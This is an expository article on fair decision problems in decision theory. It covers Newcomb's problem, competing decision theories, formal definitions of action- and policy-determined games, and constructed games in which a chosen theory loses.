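# Fair games in decision theory, and fairness relative to the agent playing

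## Decision problems and why a fairness condition is needed

In decision theory, a game is fair, roughly speaking, if doing badly in it counts against an agent's way of deciding. Decision theorists want this notion because they compare ways of deciding by their results, and it is easy to invent a game in which a given way of deciding does very badly, however sensible it may be. The notion has proved hard to define exactly. Fairness in this sense is unrelated to dividing things equally or treating people justly, so a fair game can leave one player rich and another penniless.

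An agent is anything that chooses, such as a person, a company or a computer program. A game (most authors write "decision problem") is a situation that assigns a payoff to an agent placed in it. A game can have a single player, such as someone alone in a room who can pick up either a $1 bill or a $100 bill. The payoff is a number for how good the outcome is by the agent's own standards, measured here in dollars. An action is the option the agent takes, and a decision procedure is the algorithm that takes a description of the game and produces an action. One agent may pick up the $100 bill after comparing the two amounts, and another because it always reaches to the left. Much of the difficulty about fairness arises because agents can take the same action by different procedures.

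### Newcomb's problem

The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced to other philosophers in 1969. In it, a predictor, which may be a person or a machine, forecasts what the agent will do and acts on that forecast before the agent chooses. In the version given in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), an open box holds $1,000 and a closed box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the closed box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). The predictor, whose past forecasts were right 99% of the time, put the million in the closed box if and only if she forecast one-boxing, and then she left.

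| | Closed box full | Closed box empty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take the closed box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In either column, two-boxing pays $1,000 more. The contents of the boxes will not change, so it seems silly to leave the open box behind. But players are not spread evenly across the table's cells. If the predictor is right about 99% of one-boxers and 99% of two-boxers, a one-boxer can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, while a two-boxer can expect 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

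### Five ways of deciding

An agent following causal decision theory takes the action it expects to cause the best outcome. In Newcomb's problem, it assigns probability p to the opaque box being full and holds p fixed, because nothing it does can alter the contents. It expects p × $1,000,000 from taking one box and p × $1,000,000 + $1,000 from taking both, so it takes both whatever p is. An agent following evidential decision theory takes the action that would be the best news to learn it had taken. It expects $990,000 if it takes one box and $11,000 if it takes both, so it takes one.

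Evidential decision theory also has problem cases. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) imagines a gene that makes people fond of chewing gum and also gives them fatal throat abscesses. Among carriers, 89% of those who chew gum die, compared with 99% of those who don't. Among everyone else, the figures are 8% and 11%. Chewing improves the odds of survival in both groups, but most chewers carry the gene, so learning that one has chewed is evidence that one will die. On the usual reading, an evidential agent therefore doesn't chew, which lowers its chance of survival, although some evidential theorists deny that their view implies this.

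Three newer theories are meant to recommend both one-boxing and chewing the gum. An agent following Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory decides as if it were determining the output of the abstract computation it carries out. A good predictor's forecast depends on that output, but whether the agent has the gene does not. Updateless decision theory goes back to Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) explains that an updateless agent looks for the best policy, a rule that gives an action for each possible observation, and only then uses its actual observation to look up what to do. An agent following functional decision theory chooses the output of its decision function that would bring about the best outcome. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) describes this theory as a generalisation of Dai's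 and a successor to Yudkowsky's.

The difference between an action and a policy shows up when both boxes are transparent. Suppose that the predictor is perfect and fills the second box if and only if she forecasts that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. The agent might see the second box full or empty and has two actions in each case, so there are four policies. The two policies that leave the $1,000 when the second box is full earn $1,000,000. An agent that would take both boxes in either case finds the second box empty and gets $1,000. An agent that would take both when the second box is full, but only the second when it is empty, gets nothing. These last two agents lose the million because of what they would have done on seeing a full second box, which they never see.

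### Why the winnings do not settle the matter

One-boxers have long pointed to their $990,000, and causal decision theorists do not dispute the figure. In a 1978 passage that Yudkowsky quotes, Gibbard and Harper concluded instead that if someone is good at predicting behaviour and pays well for irrational choices, irrational people will get rich. James Joyce, another causal decision theorist, illustrated the reply with a two-boxer called Rachel, who admits that she would have done better as a one-boxer like her friend Irene. Rachel envies the options Irene had but still thinks that Irene chose wrongly among them. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, writing about functional decision theory, similarly holds that taking both transparent boxes is rational, even though most people who do so leave with $1,000.

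The gum example gives this reply some force. A woman with the gene who chews is far more likely to die than a woman without it who abstains, yet the carrier chose well. Yudkowsky, a critic of causal decision theory, agrees that the two women face different background conditions and that the gap between their outcomes doesn't measure how well they decide. So a one-boxer can't just point out that one-boxers end up richer. She has to explain why the gap in Newcomb's problem reflects the quality of the players' decisions when the gap in the gum example does not.

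Yudkowsky and Soares answer that Newcomb's predictor responds only to which choice an agent will make, not to how the agent arrives at it. This is already a claim about fairness, and a causal decision theorist can ask why it is fair to pay an agent based on a prediction of a choice it has not yet made.

### Discrimination

Other games are unfair on any view. In 2012 drnickbone, a contributor to the online forum LessWrong, described one called "Discrimination" in *Problematic Problems for TDT* (timeless decision theory). Omega, the standard name for a predictor in this literature, presents the usual two boxes. The open box always holds $1,000. The closed box is empty if Omega detects that the agent is running TDT, and otherwise holds $1,000,000.

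Nothing the agent does in the room changes what is in the closed box, so every sensible agent takes both boxes. The timeless agent gets $1,000 and everyone else gets $1,001,000. Even a causal agent that mistakenly left the open box behind would get $1,000,000, which is $999,000 more than the most the timeless agent can get.

drnickbone brought the case in only as a contrast to subtler games, the forerunners of what others later called evil problems, in which a chosen procedure loses although the payoff seems to depend on choices alone. But the crude case is enough to show that no procedure can be best everywhere. Take any decision procedure D. Let Omega inspect the agent and leave the closed box empty if and only if the agent is running D. An agent running D can then get at most $1,000, and an agent running any other procedure that takes the closed box gets at least $1,000,000. The argument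 needs only that Omega can recognise D and that some other procedure would take the box. It does not matter whether D is wise or foolish. Yudkowsky had described much the same game two years earlier, with a predictor who hates the followers of an unspecified theory Q, and Yudkowsky and Soares accept the general conclusion for functional decision theory as for any other.

An agent's defeat in such a game counts for very little, according to a commenter on drnickbone's post, because it is trivial to make up a hypothetical game that favours one theory over another. A second comment there considers a version of Newcomb's problem that gives a billion dollars to any causal agent that merely turns up. A timeless agent will not be the richest player in that game, but it should still take one box and leave with $1,000,000, because the alternative is $1,000. An agent's choices can therefore be judged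 better or worse even in a rigged game, but comparing it with agents to whom the game made a different offer is no longer meaningful.

### The optimality claim

Decision theorists who judge procedures by results therefore aim for less than the best result on every game. Yudkowsky and Soares hope for a general-purpose decision theory that does at least as well as every rival on fair games, provided someone can formalise "fair". A supporter of a particular procedure would claim that it does as well as any other on every fair game.

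It helps to write out the quantifiers. Let F be the class of fair games, and let V(D, G) be the expected payoff of an agent that runs procedure D in game G. The claim that some such procedure exists is then:

∃D ∀G ∈ F ∀D′: V(D, G) ≥ V(D′, G)

In words, there is a procedure D such that, for every fair game G and every procedure D′, an agent running D can expect at least as much in G as an agent running D′.

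The order of the quantifiers matters. If "for every game" came first, the claim would be that each fair game has some procedure that does best on it, which is nearly always true and uninteresting. (The procedure "reach to the left" does as well as any when the $100 bill lies on the left.) Because D comes first, a single procedure has to do at least as well as every D′ on every game in F, even a D′ that was written for one game and fails on all the others. D does not have to do better than any D′, since ties satisfy the inequality, so more than one procedure might make the claim true. With the two bills, for example, all procedures that pick up the $100 tie.

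The formula depends on three conditions. First, V is an expected payoff because a single lucky win shows nothing. Yudkowsky counts a loss against an agent's rationality only if the agent loses systematically and can foresee this. Second, the agent needs a true description of the game. Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim to agents with accurate beliefs. This limit is needed because an agent with false information about the boxes can lose to one that guesses. Third, V has to measure all agents on the same scale. If one agent wants money and another would rather have an empty box, comparing their results doesn't show which of them decides better.

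Yudkowsky and Soares report that they have not managed to construct an intuitively fair game on which functional decision theory loses to a rival. This is somewhat encouraging, but they advocate the theory, and their failure to find such a game does not show that none exists. They also use "fair" informally, so whether such a game exists has no definite answer until someone specifies what F contains.

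### Three tests for a definition

A definition of F has to pass three tests if the optimality claim is to be worth making.

One is a test of intuition, which requires the definition to give the right answer where the answer is clear. Choosing between a $1 bill and a $100 bill is fair, and Discrimination is not. Newcomb's problem is a poor test case because its fairness is part of what one-boxers and two-boxers disagree about, but a definition must still classify it as fair or unfair. If Newcomb's problem is in F, causal decision theory cannot be the D of the optimality claim, since its followers earn $11,000 where one-boxers earn $990,000. The choice to include or exclude the problem should therefore not depend on whether we like that result.

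The optimality claim should also be neither false nor true by definition. If F contains every game, Discrimination and similar games are counterexamples to the claim. Suppose instead that a supporter of D calls a game fair just when D does at least as well on it as any other procedure. The claim is then true by definition, because it means only that D does best wherever D does best. The same approach would make it optimal to always take the alphabetically first option. F can also be too small to be useful even if its definition doesn't mention D. If F contains only the games in which all procedures earn the same, every procedure is optimal, and F excludes even the choice between the two bills.

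The last test is neutrality, which requires that the definition not favour one procedure. A definition might exclude every game in which Omega checks for timeless decision theory but keep the games in which Omega checks for causal decision theory. It could still pass the test of substance, because a timeless agent might lose some other game in F. But it would protect timeless agents from a kind of game that causal agents still have to face, so a win for timeless decision theory under that definition would persuade nobody. One way to check for this bias is to swap the two theories throughout a game's rules and see whether the verdict on its fairness changes. The swap is easy in Discrimination, because the rules name the victim. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they know of no principled and general way to make the swap when a game contains a working copy of an agent instead of a name.

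## Fairness as payoff that depends only on what the agent does

Discrimination looks unfair because a timeless agent and a causal agent do exactly the same thing in this game but receive very different sums. The most common definition of a fair game excludes such cases by letting the payoff depend on what an agent does but on nothing else about the agent.

### The definition in symbols

For an agent a and a game E, write act(a, E) for the action that a takes in E and pay(a, E) for the payoff that a receives. The game is action-determined if:

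∀a ∀b: act(a, E) = act(b, E) ⇒ pay(a, E) = pay(b, E)

An environment E is fair in this sense if any two agents that act alike in E get the same payoff. A single list of actions and their payoffs then describes the game for every agent. Yudkowsky remarks that decision theorists already rely on this whenever they use a payoff table whose rows are actions. If the rows were theories, with $1,000,000 for followers of one and $1,000 for followers of another, nobody would accept the table as proof that the first theory was more rational.

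The condition is agent-neutral, meaning that it refers to no particular agent and applies to every decision procedure. It is the same whether the agent uses causal or timeless decision theory.

"Any two agents" has to mean any two possible agents, including those that have never played. Yudkowsky imagines two vaccines, A and B, that make people ill for a while. Everyone on record who took A was ill for a week, and everyone who took B was ill for a month. But suppose that people come in two genotypes, G and H. Vaccine A makes both types ill for a week. Vaccine B makes a G ill for a month and an H ill for only a day, and by coincidence no H has ever tried it. The game isn't action-determined, because an H who took B would recover sooner than a G who did, but the record doesn't show this.

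When chance is involved, pay(a, E) has to be a lottery, a set of possible payoffs with their probabilities. If a predictor fills the closed box for 90% of one-boxers at random, some one-boxers leave with nothing, but they all had the same 90% chance of a full box.

The definition also needs a list of actions that doesn't refer to motives. If "taking box A because it comes first in the alphabet" could count as an action, almost any game would be action-determined, because the description of what two agents did could include every difference between them.

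### From actions to policies

The transparent version of Newcomb's problem does not meet the condition. With a perfect predictor, its four policies turn out as follows.

| If the second box is full | If it is empty | What the agent sees and does | Payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave the $1,000 | Leave the $1,000 | Sees it full, takes only that box | $1,000,000 |
| Leave the $1,000 | Take both | Sees it full, takes only that box | $1,000,000 |
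| Take both | Take both | Sees it empty, takes both | $1,000 |
| Take both | Leave the $1,000 | Sees it empty, takes only that box | $0 |

Three of these agents take the second box and leave the $1,000. Two of them become millionaires and the other gets nothing, so the game is not action-determined. Yet the predictor has no interest in anyone's decision procedure. She looks only at what the agent would do. To admit the game, one compares policies instead of actions. Write pol(a, E) for a's policy in E. The game is policy-determined if:

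∀a ∀b: pol(a, E) = pol(b, E) ⇒ pay(a, E) = pay(b, E)

If an agent observes nothing before it acts, its policy is its action, and the two conditions are equivalent. Otherwise neither implies the other. Suppose a host shows left-handed players a red card and right-handed players a blue one, then pays $10 for "yes" and nothing for "no". The payoff depends only on the answer, so the game is action-determined. But if a left-handed player and a right-handed player both have the policy of saying yes to red and no to blue, only the left-handed one gets paid, so the payoff doesn't depend only on policy. The game still seems fair, since a sensible player says yes to either card, so a broad definition of fairness might accept games that meet either condition.

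### What Yudkowsky and Soares allow

Both conditions derive from what Yudkowsky in 2010 called "decision-determined" problems, in which all agents who make the same decision receive the same payoff, whichever algorithm produced it. Because records can be misleading, as with the vaccines, he defines the property by the mechanism that turns choices into payoffs. At every step, the mechanism may refer to only one feature of the agent, its "decision-type", which is the sort of choice it makes at some decision in the game. In Newcomb's problem, the decision-type determines whether the predictor fills the box at 7 a.m. and which boxes the agent takes at 8 a.m. The mechanism never refers to the agent's algorithm, genes, name, age or sex.

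Requiring that the mechanism not refer to the agent's algorithm is slightly stricter than the formula, which only requires that agents that act alike get the same payoff. For example, a host might read an agent's source code, add $5 to the prize if the agent uses causal decision theory, and then take the $5 away again. Agents that act alike still get the same payoff, but the mechanism has referred to the algorithm.

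Yudkowsky adds that the mechanism may refer only to decisions that the agent definitely faces at some point. Read literally, this excludes transparent Newcomb, because an agent that would take both boxes on seeing the second one full never sees it full. He doesn't seem to want that result, since he argues that any agent able to rewrite its own algorithm in advance would choose one that leaves the thousand behind in that game. The policy version avoids this problem because a policy includes what the agent would do in situations that never arise.

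Yudkowsky and Soares say, more loosely, that a problem is fair when the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behaviour in the dilemma at hand. So a problem is unfair if a mind reader gives $1,000,000 to agents she expects to two-box in Newcomb's problem, because she is paying for behaviour in a different dilemma. "Behaviour" could mean an action or a policy. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a form of functional decision theory that selects policies, but for simplicity they write mostly about actions, because as far as they can tell the difference matters only in games with several agents.

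Yudkowsky uses "action-determined" for a narrower class of problems, in which the mechanism may refer only to actions the agent has already performed. Newcomb's predictor moves before the agent does, so he counts the problem as decision-determined but not action-determined. Newcomb's problem is action-determined by the formula above, which ignores timing.

Yudkowsky argues that no agent can outperform a causal decision theorist in the narrower class of problems, where being a certain sort of chooser has effects only after the choice is made. For the wider class, he constructs an agent called Gloria, who knows the payoff for each decision-type and makes the decision whose type has the highest expected payoff. Each decision-type has the same payoff for every agent, so no agent can expect to do better than Gloria. She takes one box in Newcomb's problem.

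Each class has an agent that does best in it, so deciding which class contains the fair games more or less decides which agent is rational. Yudkowsky can say that the wider class includes the narrower one, and that Gloria does as well as a causal agent in the narrower class. A causal theorist can answer that the extra games don't test choices at all.

Using Gloria's success to prove the optimality claim assumes that she can work out the list of payoffs. That may be impossible in a game that contains a copy of her, which is how evil problems cause trouble for this definition.

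### Five games classified

The definition gives these verdicts on five games in which the agent observes nothing relevant before choosing.

| Game | What agents that act alike receive | Action-determined? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $10 for choosing X, nothing for choosing Y | The same | Yes |
| Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor | The same: $1,000,000 for one box, $1,000 for both | Yes |
| Newcomb's problem with 1% error | The same expected payoff: $990,000 for one box, $11,000 for both | Yes, if the error rate is the same for all agents |
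| $10 for choosing X because X comes first in the alphabet, otherwise nothing | $10 or nothing for choosing X | No |
| Newcomb's problem, but Omega fills the box if and only if the player consciously endorses one-boxing | $1,000,000 or nothing for one box, $1,001,000 or $1,000 for both | No |

The proviso about error rates matters. Suppose that a predictor predicts careful reasoners with 99% accuracy and impulsive people with only 60%. A careful one-boxer then expects $990,000 and an impulsive one $600,000, although both take one box. Nozick's original version of Newcomb's problem has a similar flaw. Yudkowsky points out that Nozick's predictor leaves the box empty if she expects the agent to decide by tossing a coin. Someone who takes one box after a coin toss therefore does worse than someone who takes it after thinking. The original game is not decision-determined, unless tossing a coin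 counts as a separate policy. Yudkowsky removes the clause by assuming that the predictor is equally reliable for every algorithm and can foresee coin tosses.

The alphabetising agent chooses whichever option comes first in the alphabet. It does badly in most games and very well in games designed for it. In Yudkowsky's harshest version, box A holds $1,000 and box B holds $2,000, and a superintelligence will kill the player's small daughter unless the player chooses by alphabetical order. Taking box A to save her doesn't work, because the superintelligence monitors the player's thoughts and would recognise that the player was reasoning about consequences. An artificial agent with access to its own code could save the child by rewriting itself to alphabetise for one hour on the relevant day. This would be sensible, but it wouldn't show that alphabetising is a good way to decide.

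Such agents lose their advantage in an action-determined game. If the game paid $10 for choosing X whatever the reason, the alphabetiser would get $10 and so would anyone who compared the two sums. Newcomb's predictor doesn't favour alphabetisers either, since she pays any agent who predictably takes one box, including evidential agents and coin-tossers.

A game that rewards conscious endorsement of one-boxing is closer to the border between fair and unfair, since endorsing one-boxing sounds much like deciding to one-box. But a player might sincerely endorse it, misunderstand the instructions and take both boxes. This player leaves with $1,001,000, while a convinced two-boxer who also takes both leaves with $1,000. Someone who takes one box out of habit, without endorsing anything, gets nothing. The game is unfair under this definition because Omega is paying for a state of mind. Yudkowsky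 closes a related loophole by refusing to separate decisions from acts. He recalls a rabbi who avoided a red light by driving through a petrol station, and thought this permissible so long as he intended to buy petrol when he turned in. For Yudkowsky, a decision-type is what the agent ends up doing, whatever it resolved along the way.

### The million that two-boxers never had

By this standard Newcomb's problem is fair, and agents who follow causal decision theory lose a fair game. Causal theorists reply that two-boxers never had the chance to win a million, whatever the predictor's motives. In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells traces this reply to Gibbard and Harper and develops it with a game he calls Bluecomb. David Lewis endorsed the reply in 1981, and Joyce did so later.

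Bluecomb uses the same boxes as Newcomb's problem, but the day before the game an observer looks at the player's eyes. She puts $1,000,000 in the closed box if she judges them to be blue and leaves it empty otherwise. Blue, who has blue eyes, plays every month and always takes one box. Green, who has green eyes, always takes both. In nearly every month, Blue makes $1,000,000 and Green makes $1,000. Yet Blue forgoes $1,000 each time, while Green couldn't have done any better. Blue's larger winnings therefore don't show that Blue is the better decision-maker.

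One-boxers make this kind of inference in Newcomb's problem, where it is known as the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument. Wells considers two versions. In the first, the rational choice is the one that maximises expected return, which is one-boxing. But expected return in this sense is what agents maximise under evidential decision theory, so a causal theorist has no reason to accept the premise. The second, better version is an inference to the best explanation. Followers of evidential decision theory end up richer on average than followers of causal decision theory, and the best explanation is supposed to be that they had better advice.

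1. When an agent chooses, the closed box is already full or already empty, and nothing the agent does can alter this.
2. How well an agent fares depends on its circumstances as well as on its choice.
3. Circumstances outside an agent's control have no bearing on whether it chose rationally.
4. Nearly all one-boxers choose in front of a full box, and nearly all two-boxers in front of an empty one.
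5. The difference in circumstances therefore explains the difference in wealth, which is no evidence that two-boxers choose badly.

Some people shorten this to the complaint that the predictor rewards irrationality. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, considers this false because the predictor pays for predicted one-boxing, and a game that paid for predicted irrationality would be very different. He reads Gibbard, Harper and Lewis as claiming only that the predictor rewards a choice that happens to be irrational. He thinks that, given their view of rationality, they should accept that rational agents end up worse off.

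Gibbard and Harper also tried to show that the argument from riches has an absurd consequence. In their transparent version, a million people open the closed box before deciding whether to take the $1,000. One per cent of them, 10,000 people, find $1,000,000, and only 100 of these also take the $1,000. If one-boxers are right because they are rich, then people who can see that they have the million should still refuse the extra thousand. Yudkowsky accepts this conclusion. He argues that refusing seems absurd only according to the theories that recommend taking the money, and that anyone who tests each new theory by its agreement with the old one will never change theories. This is a fair point about method, but it will do little to persuade someone who is convinced, independently of any theory, that one should pick up a visible $1,000.

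### Where Newcomb's problem differs from Bluecomb

Under this definition, Bluecomb is unfair and Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor is fair. In Bluecomb, a blue-eyed player who takes one box gets $1,000,000 and a green-eyed player who does the same gets nothing, so the payoff depends partly on eye color. In Newcomb's problem, everyone who takes one box gets the million.

Wells makes the games more alike by supposing that Newcomb's predictor relies on a brain scan. The predictor fills the box if and only if the brain has a property E, which one-boxers tend to have and two-boxers tend to lack. If someone without E could take one box, that person would get nothing, and the game would no longer be action-determined. If everyone who takes one box must have E, because E is whatever in the brain produces the choice, the game remains action-determined, and E is much less like eye colour.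 Newcomb's problem is usually stated without specifying which kind of property the predictor detects.

Even so, this does not refute the objection. Property E and the contents of the box are both in place before the agent chooses, however closely Property E is tied to the choice. The two sides disagree about which opportunities to compare. The table shows the opportunities open to Eva, who takes one box, and Casey, who takes both, when the predictor is perfect.

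| | By choosing an act once the boxes are set | By choosing a policy before the prediction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Eva | $1,000,000 or $1,001,000 | $1,000,000 or $1,000 |
| Casey | $0 or $1,000 | $1,000,000 or $1,000 |

Eva and Casey have unequal opportunities over acts but equal opportunities over policies. A causal theorist judges the game from the agent's position at the moment of choice, takes the contents of the boxes as given, and finds the game unequal. The definition applies to the whole game, viewed from outside, where every agent faces the same list of payoffs. The verdict on fairness therefore depends on whether one judges from the agent's position. Each side can also object to a payoff that the other counts as available. The causal theorist counts $1,001,000 among Eva's options, although no player ever receives that sum if the predictor is perfect. Under the definition, $1,000,000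 is open to Casey, although it was already out of reach when Casey had to choose.

One argument for comparing policies is that causal agents do so themselves if asked early enough. Before the predictor has examined her, a causal agent will accept a binding commitment to take one box, because the commitment will cause the predictor to fill it, but she will refuse one to give up chewing gum, because it cannot change her genes. Yudkowsky and Soares, who use smoking instead of gum, conclude that the two cases differ in a way that matters for decisions. A one-boxer can therefore treat the gap in Newcomb's problem as evidence about how people decide without saying the same of the gum case. Casey can grant all of this and still object that a chance to commit yesterday is not available today, and that Casey may never have had one.

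Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, challenges the idea of opportunity behind Casey's reply. In a Frankfurt case, someone stands ready to force an agent to do something but never has to, because the agent does it unprompted. Advocates of these cases say that the agent had no opportunity to do otherwise. Ahmed argues that anyone who accepts this can't also defend two-boxing by saying that two-boxers had no opportunity to get rich. If he is right, this defence is available only to two-boxers who reject the usual reading of Frankfurt cases.

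A critic might object that decisions exist to bring about results through actions, so a game that responds to decisions in any way other than through the actions they produce is as arbitrary as one that pays people for believing that the sky is green. Yudkowsky answers with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A traveller stranded in the desert promises a passing driver a reward for taking him home. He cannot lie convincingly, and once he is home he will have no selfish reason to pay. In Yudkowsky's version, the rescue costs the driver $20 in food and petrol, and the reward is $100. A selfish driver picks up travellers who will pay and leaves the rest, without meaning to reward or punish anyone's rationality. Games that respond to predicted actions can therefore arise from ordinary self-interest.

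Yudkowsky concedes that a real encounter in the desert is not strictly decision-determined, because some people blush more readily than others and some wrongly believe that they will pay. Two travellers who would both pay might therefore face different odds of rescue. If few real games are strictly decision-determined, a theory that wins every game of that kind may still lose real games like this one.

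### A game with equal opportunities over acts

Wells thinks winnings do count when all players have the same opportunities at the moment of choice. He has built a game of this kind in which, he says, agents who follow evidential decision theory lose.

A distributor tosses a fair coin and puts either a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 invoice in a box. The player may take the box for free or buy it for $3,000, so buying looks pointless. A predictor then forecasts whether the player will buy the box and sets a light. If the box holds the cheque and she forecast that the player would take it for free, she turns the light on. If it holds the invoice and she forecast a purchase, she turns the light off. Otherwise she tosses a coin to set it. The player can look at the light for free or pay $2,000 to choose without looking.

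Suppose Eva, an evidential agent who trusts the predictor completely, sees that the light is on. Buying would be evidence that the predictor forecast a purchase, and after that forecast the light can be on only if the box holds the cheque. She would therefore expect a certain gain of $3,000 from buying. Taking the box for free would leave a one-in-three chance of the invoice, for an expected gain of about $2,667. If the light is off, buying has an expected loss of about $3,667, and taking the box for free means a certain loss of $4,000. Eva would buy in either case, losing $2,000 on average. She foresees this, pays $2,000 to avoid looking, takes the box for free and loses $1,000 on average. A causal agent looks, takes the box for free whatever the light shows, and gains $1,000 on average.

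The coin settled the contents before the predictor arrived, so Eva's box was no worse than anyone else's. Nothing about her except her policy affects her payoff either. No policy changes what is in the box, so an agent looking for the best policy would also take the box for free. If Wells is right, evidential decision theory loses a game that is fair over acts and over policies, but functional decision theory does not. *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* defends the evidential side, arguing that Wells's example yields four possible decision problems and that evidential agents do at least as well as causal ones in each.

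### Why counting the money is not neutral

One cannot settle the dispute over Newcomb's problem by running the game many times and seeing which way of deciding earns more. Greene's comparison of decision theory with drug trials shows why. A trial varies one thing, holds others fixed and records the effect, but in Newcomb's problem the result depends on what one chooses to vary and hold fixed.

If the experimenter varies the act and holds the prediction fixed, two-boxing earns $1,000 more every time. If she lets the prediction vary with the act, one-boxing earns far more on average. If she instead varies the decision theory that the agent adopted before the prediction, theories that recommend one-boxing do better, in the transparent game as well as the ordinary one. All three results are correct, but none of them shows which experiment measures rationality. A causal theorist will choose the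 first experiment because the act can't change the prediction, and an evidential theorist will choose the second because the act is evidence about the prediction. Each therefore has reason to prefer the experiment in which their own theory does best.

Greene thinks the experiment should vary decision theories, at least for judging whether one-boxing is rational. He argues that rationality should not be a handicap, so when agents have the same goals, abilities, beliefs and luck, the rational ones are those who tend to do best. This is a reason to choose that experiment, but a two-boxer who holds that rationality is a property of acts can reject the argument.

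His approach still needs a fairness condition, which he calls theory-extensionality: the terms on which an agent wins or loses must not refer essentially to its decision theory. Without this condition, he says, testing a decision theory would be like testing a flu treatment by poisoning exactly the patients who received it. Newcomb's problem meets the condition because the predictor pays for predicted one-boxing, but a problem in which a demon kills causal decision theorists does not.

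Greene adds a restriction on timing that the two formulas lack. His trial starts when an agent can adopt a decision theory, so if the predictor made her forecast before the agent was born, the trial no longer tests the agent's way of deciding, though it might test whatever produced the agent. Such a game can still be action-determined by the formula, which requires only that agents who act alike get the same payoff.

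Greene also requires that agents have accurate beliefs and unlimited capacity to calculate. Even then, he leaves open whether any decision theory does best in every remaining game, and he suspects that none does.

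## Fair-looking problems on which a chosen decision theory loses

An argument supports Greene's suspicion if fair games are the action-determined ones. In 2012, drnickbone described action-determined games in which a timeless agent earns less than its rivals, and commenters soon extended the idea to other theories. In late 2014, Benja Fallenstein, who wrote *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* with Soares, turned the argument into a theorem about agents and games written in formal logic. Fallenstein also proved a second theorem, which shows that part of the optimality claim still holds.

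### A simulation of a timeless agent

In *Problematic Problems for TDT*, Omega presents the usual two boxes, with $1,000 in the open one. Omega, who always tells the truth, announces that it has already simulated an agent running timeless decision theory playing this same game. Omega put $1,000,000 in the closed box if the simulated agent took only that box, and left it empty if the agent took both. Omega doesn't reveal which happened.

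A timeless player runs the same computation as the simulated agent, on the same input, so the two must make the same choice. If they take both boxes, the closed box is empty and the player gets $1,000. If they take only the closed box, the player gets $1,000,000, so the timeless player does that. A causal agent takes both boxes, as it always does, and gets $1,001,000. An evidential agent can work out that the simulated agent took one box, and its own choice is no evidence about that, so it takes both as well.

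The closed box is full whoever is playing, so anyone who takes it alone gets $1,000,000 and anyone who takes both gets $1,001,000. The game is action-determined, and unlike in Discrimination, Omega never looks at the player. Yet the timeless agent takes only the closed box, so it earns less than everyone else who thinks the game through. The gap can be much wider than $1,000. If the open box holds $999,000, the timeless agent still leaves it behind, and the others get $1,999,000.

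Some commenters objected that the timeless agent is not playing the same game as the others. Every other player knows that it is not the simulated agent, but the timeless agent can't be sure of this, because of the procedure it runs rather than anything it decides. Another commenter accepted this and concluded that Yudkowsky's definition of fairness had missed a kind of unfairness. That seems right, since the definition leaves out what agents can know.

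The timeless agent's trouble also seems to depend on a trivial detail. Suppose Alice and Bob are timeless programs, identical except for a code comment giving the program's name. Omega shows the player the code it simulated, which is Alice's. Alice sees that it matches her own code and has to take one box. Bob sees Alice's name in the comment, infers that he is not the simulated agent, works out that Alice takes one box, and takes both.

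But this trick doesn't save timeless decision theory. As drnickbone replied, every version of the theory has a game in which Omega simulates exactly that version, so Bob loses when Omega simulates Bob. Omega can also withhold the simulated agent's code and reveal only that the agent used timeless decision theory, so that Bob can't find any difference between that agent and himself. drnickbone also worried that programs which exploit such small differences would stop cooperating with near-copies of themselves in other games, but the commenter who proposed Alice and Bob thought a well-written program could avoid this.

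In another version, Omega does not single out one theory. It tosses a coin and simulates a causal agent on heads or a timeless agent on tails, then fills the closed box if the simulated agent took one box. The table gives each player's expected payoff, depending on what agents of each type do.

| Causal agents | Timeless agents | A causal player expects | A timeless player expects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
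| Take both | Take one | $501,000 | $500,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Take one | Take one | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

The top row shows what actually happens. Swapping the names of the two theories leaves the rules unchanged, so the game passes the test for bias that Discrimination fails, but the causal agent still gets $1,000 more. If the timeless agent imitated the causal agent, its expected payoff would fall to $1,000. One commenter concluded that the causal agent is making a mistake, not outplaying anyone. The mistake costs it $499,000, since it would expect $1,000,000 if causal agents took one box, and it costs the timeless agent a similar amount.

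This is a reasonable defence of the timeless agent's choice, but the timeless agent still earns less, so it doesn't rescue the optimality claim.

### Ten boxes

Causal agents do not have this weakness in the original two-box version. If Omega simulates a causal agent, the simulated agent takes both boxes, so the closed box is empty and no agent does better than the causal agent, who gets $1,000. But a commenter pointed out that drnickbone's other game works against any theory, using "XDT" to stand for whichever theory is chosen.

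Omega presents ten numbered boxes, and the player may take only one. Omega has simulated an XDT agent in this game many times to work out how likely the agent is to take each box. It has put $1,000,000 in the box the agent is least likely to take. If several boxes tie, Omega uses the one with the lowest number.

If XDT always picks the same box, an XDT player wins nothing. It can do better by choosing at random. The probabilities with which the simulated agent takes the ten boxes add up to 1, so the smallest is at most 1/10. The prize is in the box with the smallest probability, and the real XDT player takes that box with the same probability, so it has at most a 10% chance of winning. With a thousand boxes, its chance would be at most 0.1%. An XDT player does best by choosing evenly among the boxes, and Omega then breaks the tie by putting the money in box 1. An agent that doesn't run XDT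 can work this out and take box 1, winning for certain.

Randomising does help in a similar game where Omega simulates whoever is playing. Omega puts $100 in whichever of two boxes the simulated player did not take. A player who tosses a coin wins half the time, and nobody can do better, because Omega would simulate a cleverer player too. In the ten-box game, Omega simulates XDT no matter who is playing. XDT's coin tosses don't hide the prize from other players, because Omega places it according to the probabilities, not the result of any one toss.

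The prize's location can depend on very small differences in XDT's probabilities. If XDT took one box with a probability just below 10%, the prize would move there, and a rival would have to calculate XDT's probabilities precisely enough to notice. This would make the rival's task harder, but it wouldn't help XDT, whose chance of getting the prize would be slightly below 10%.

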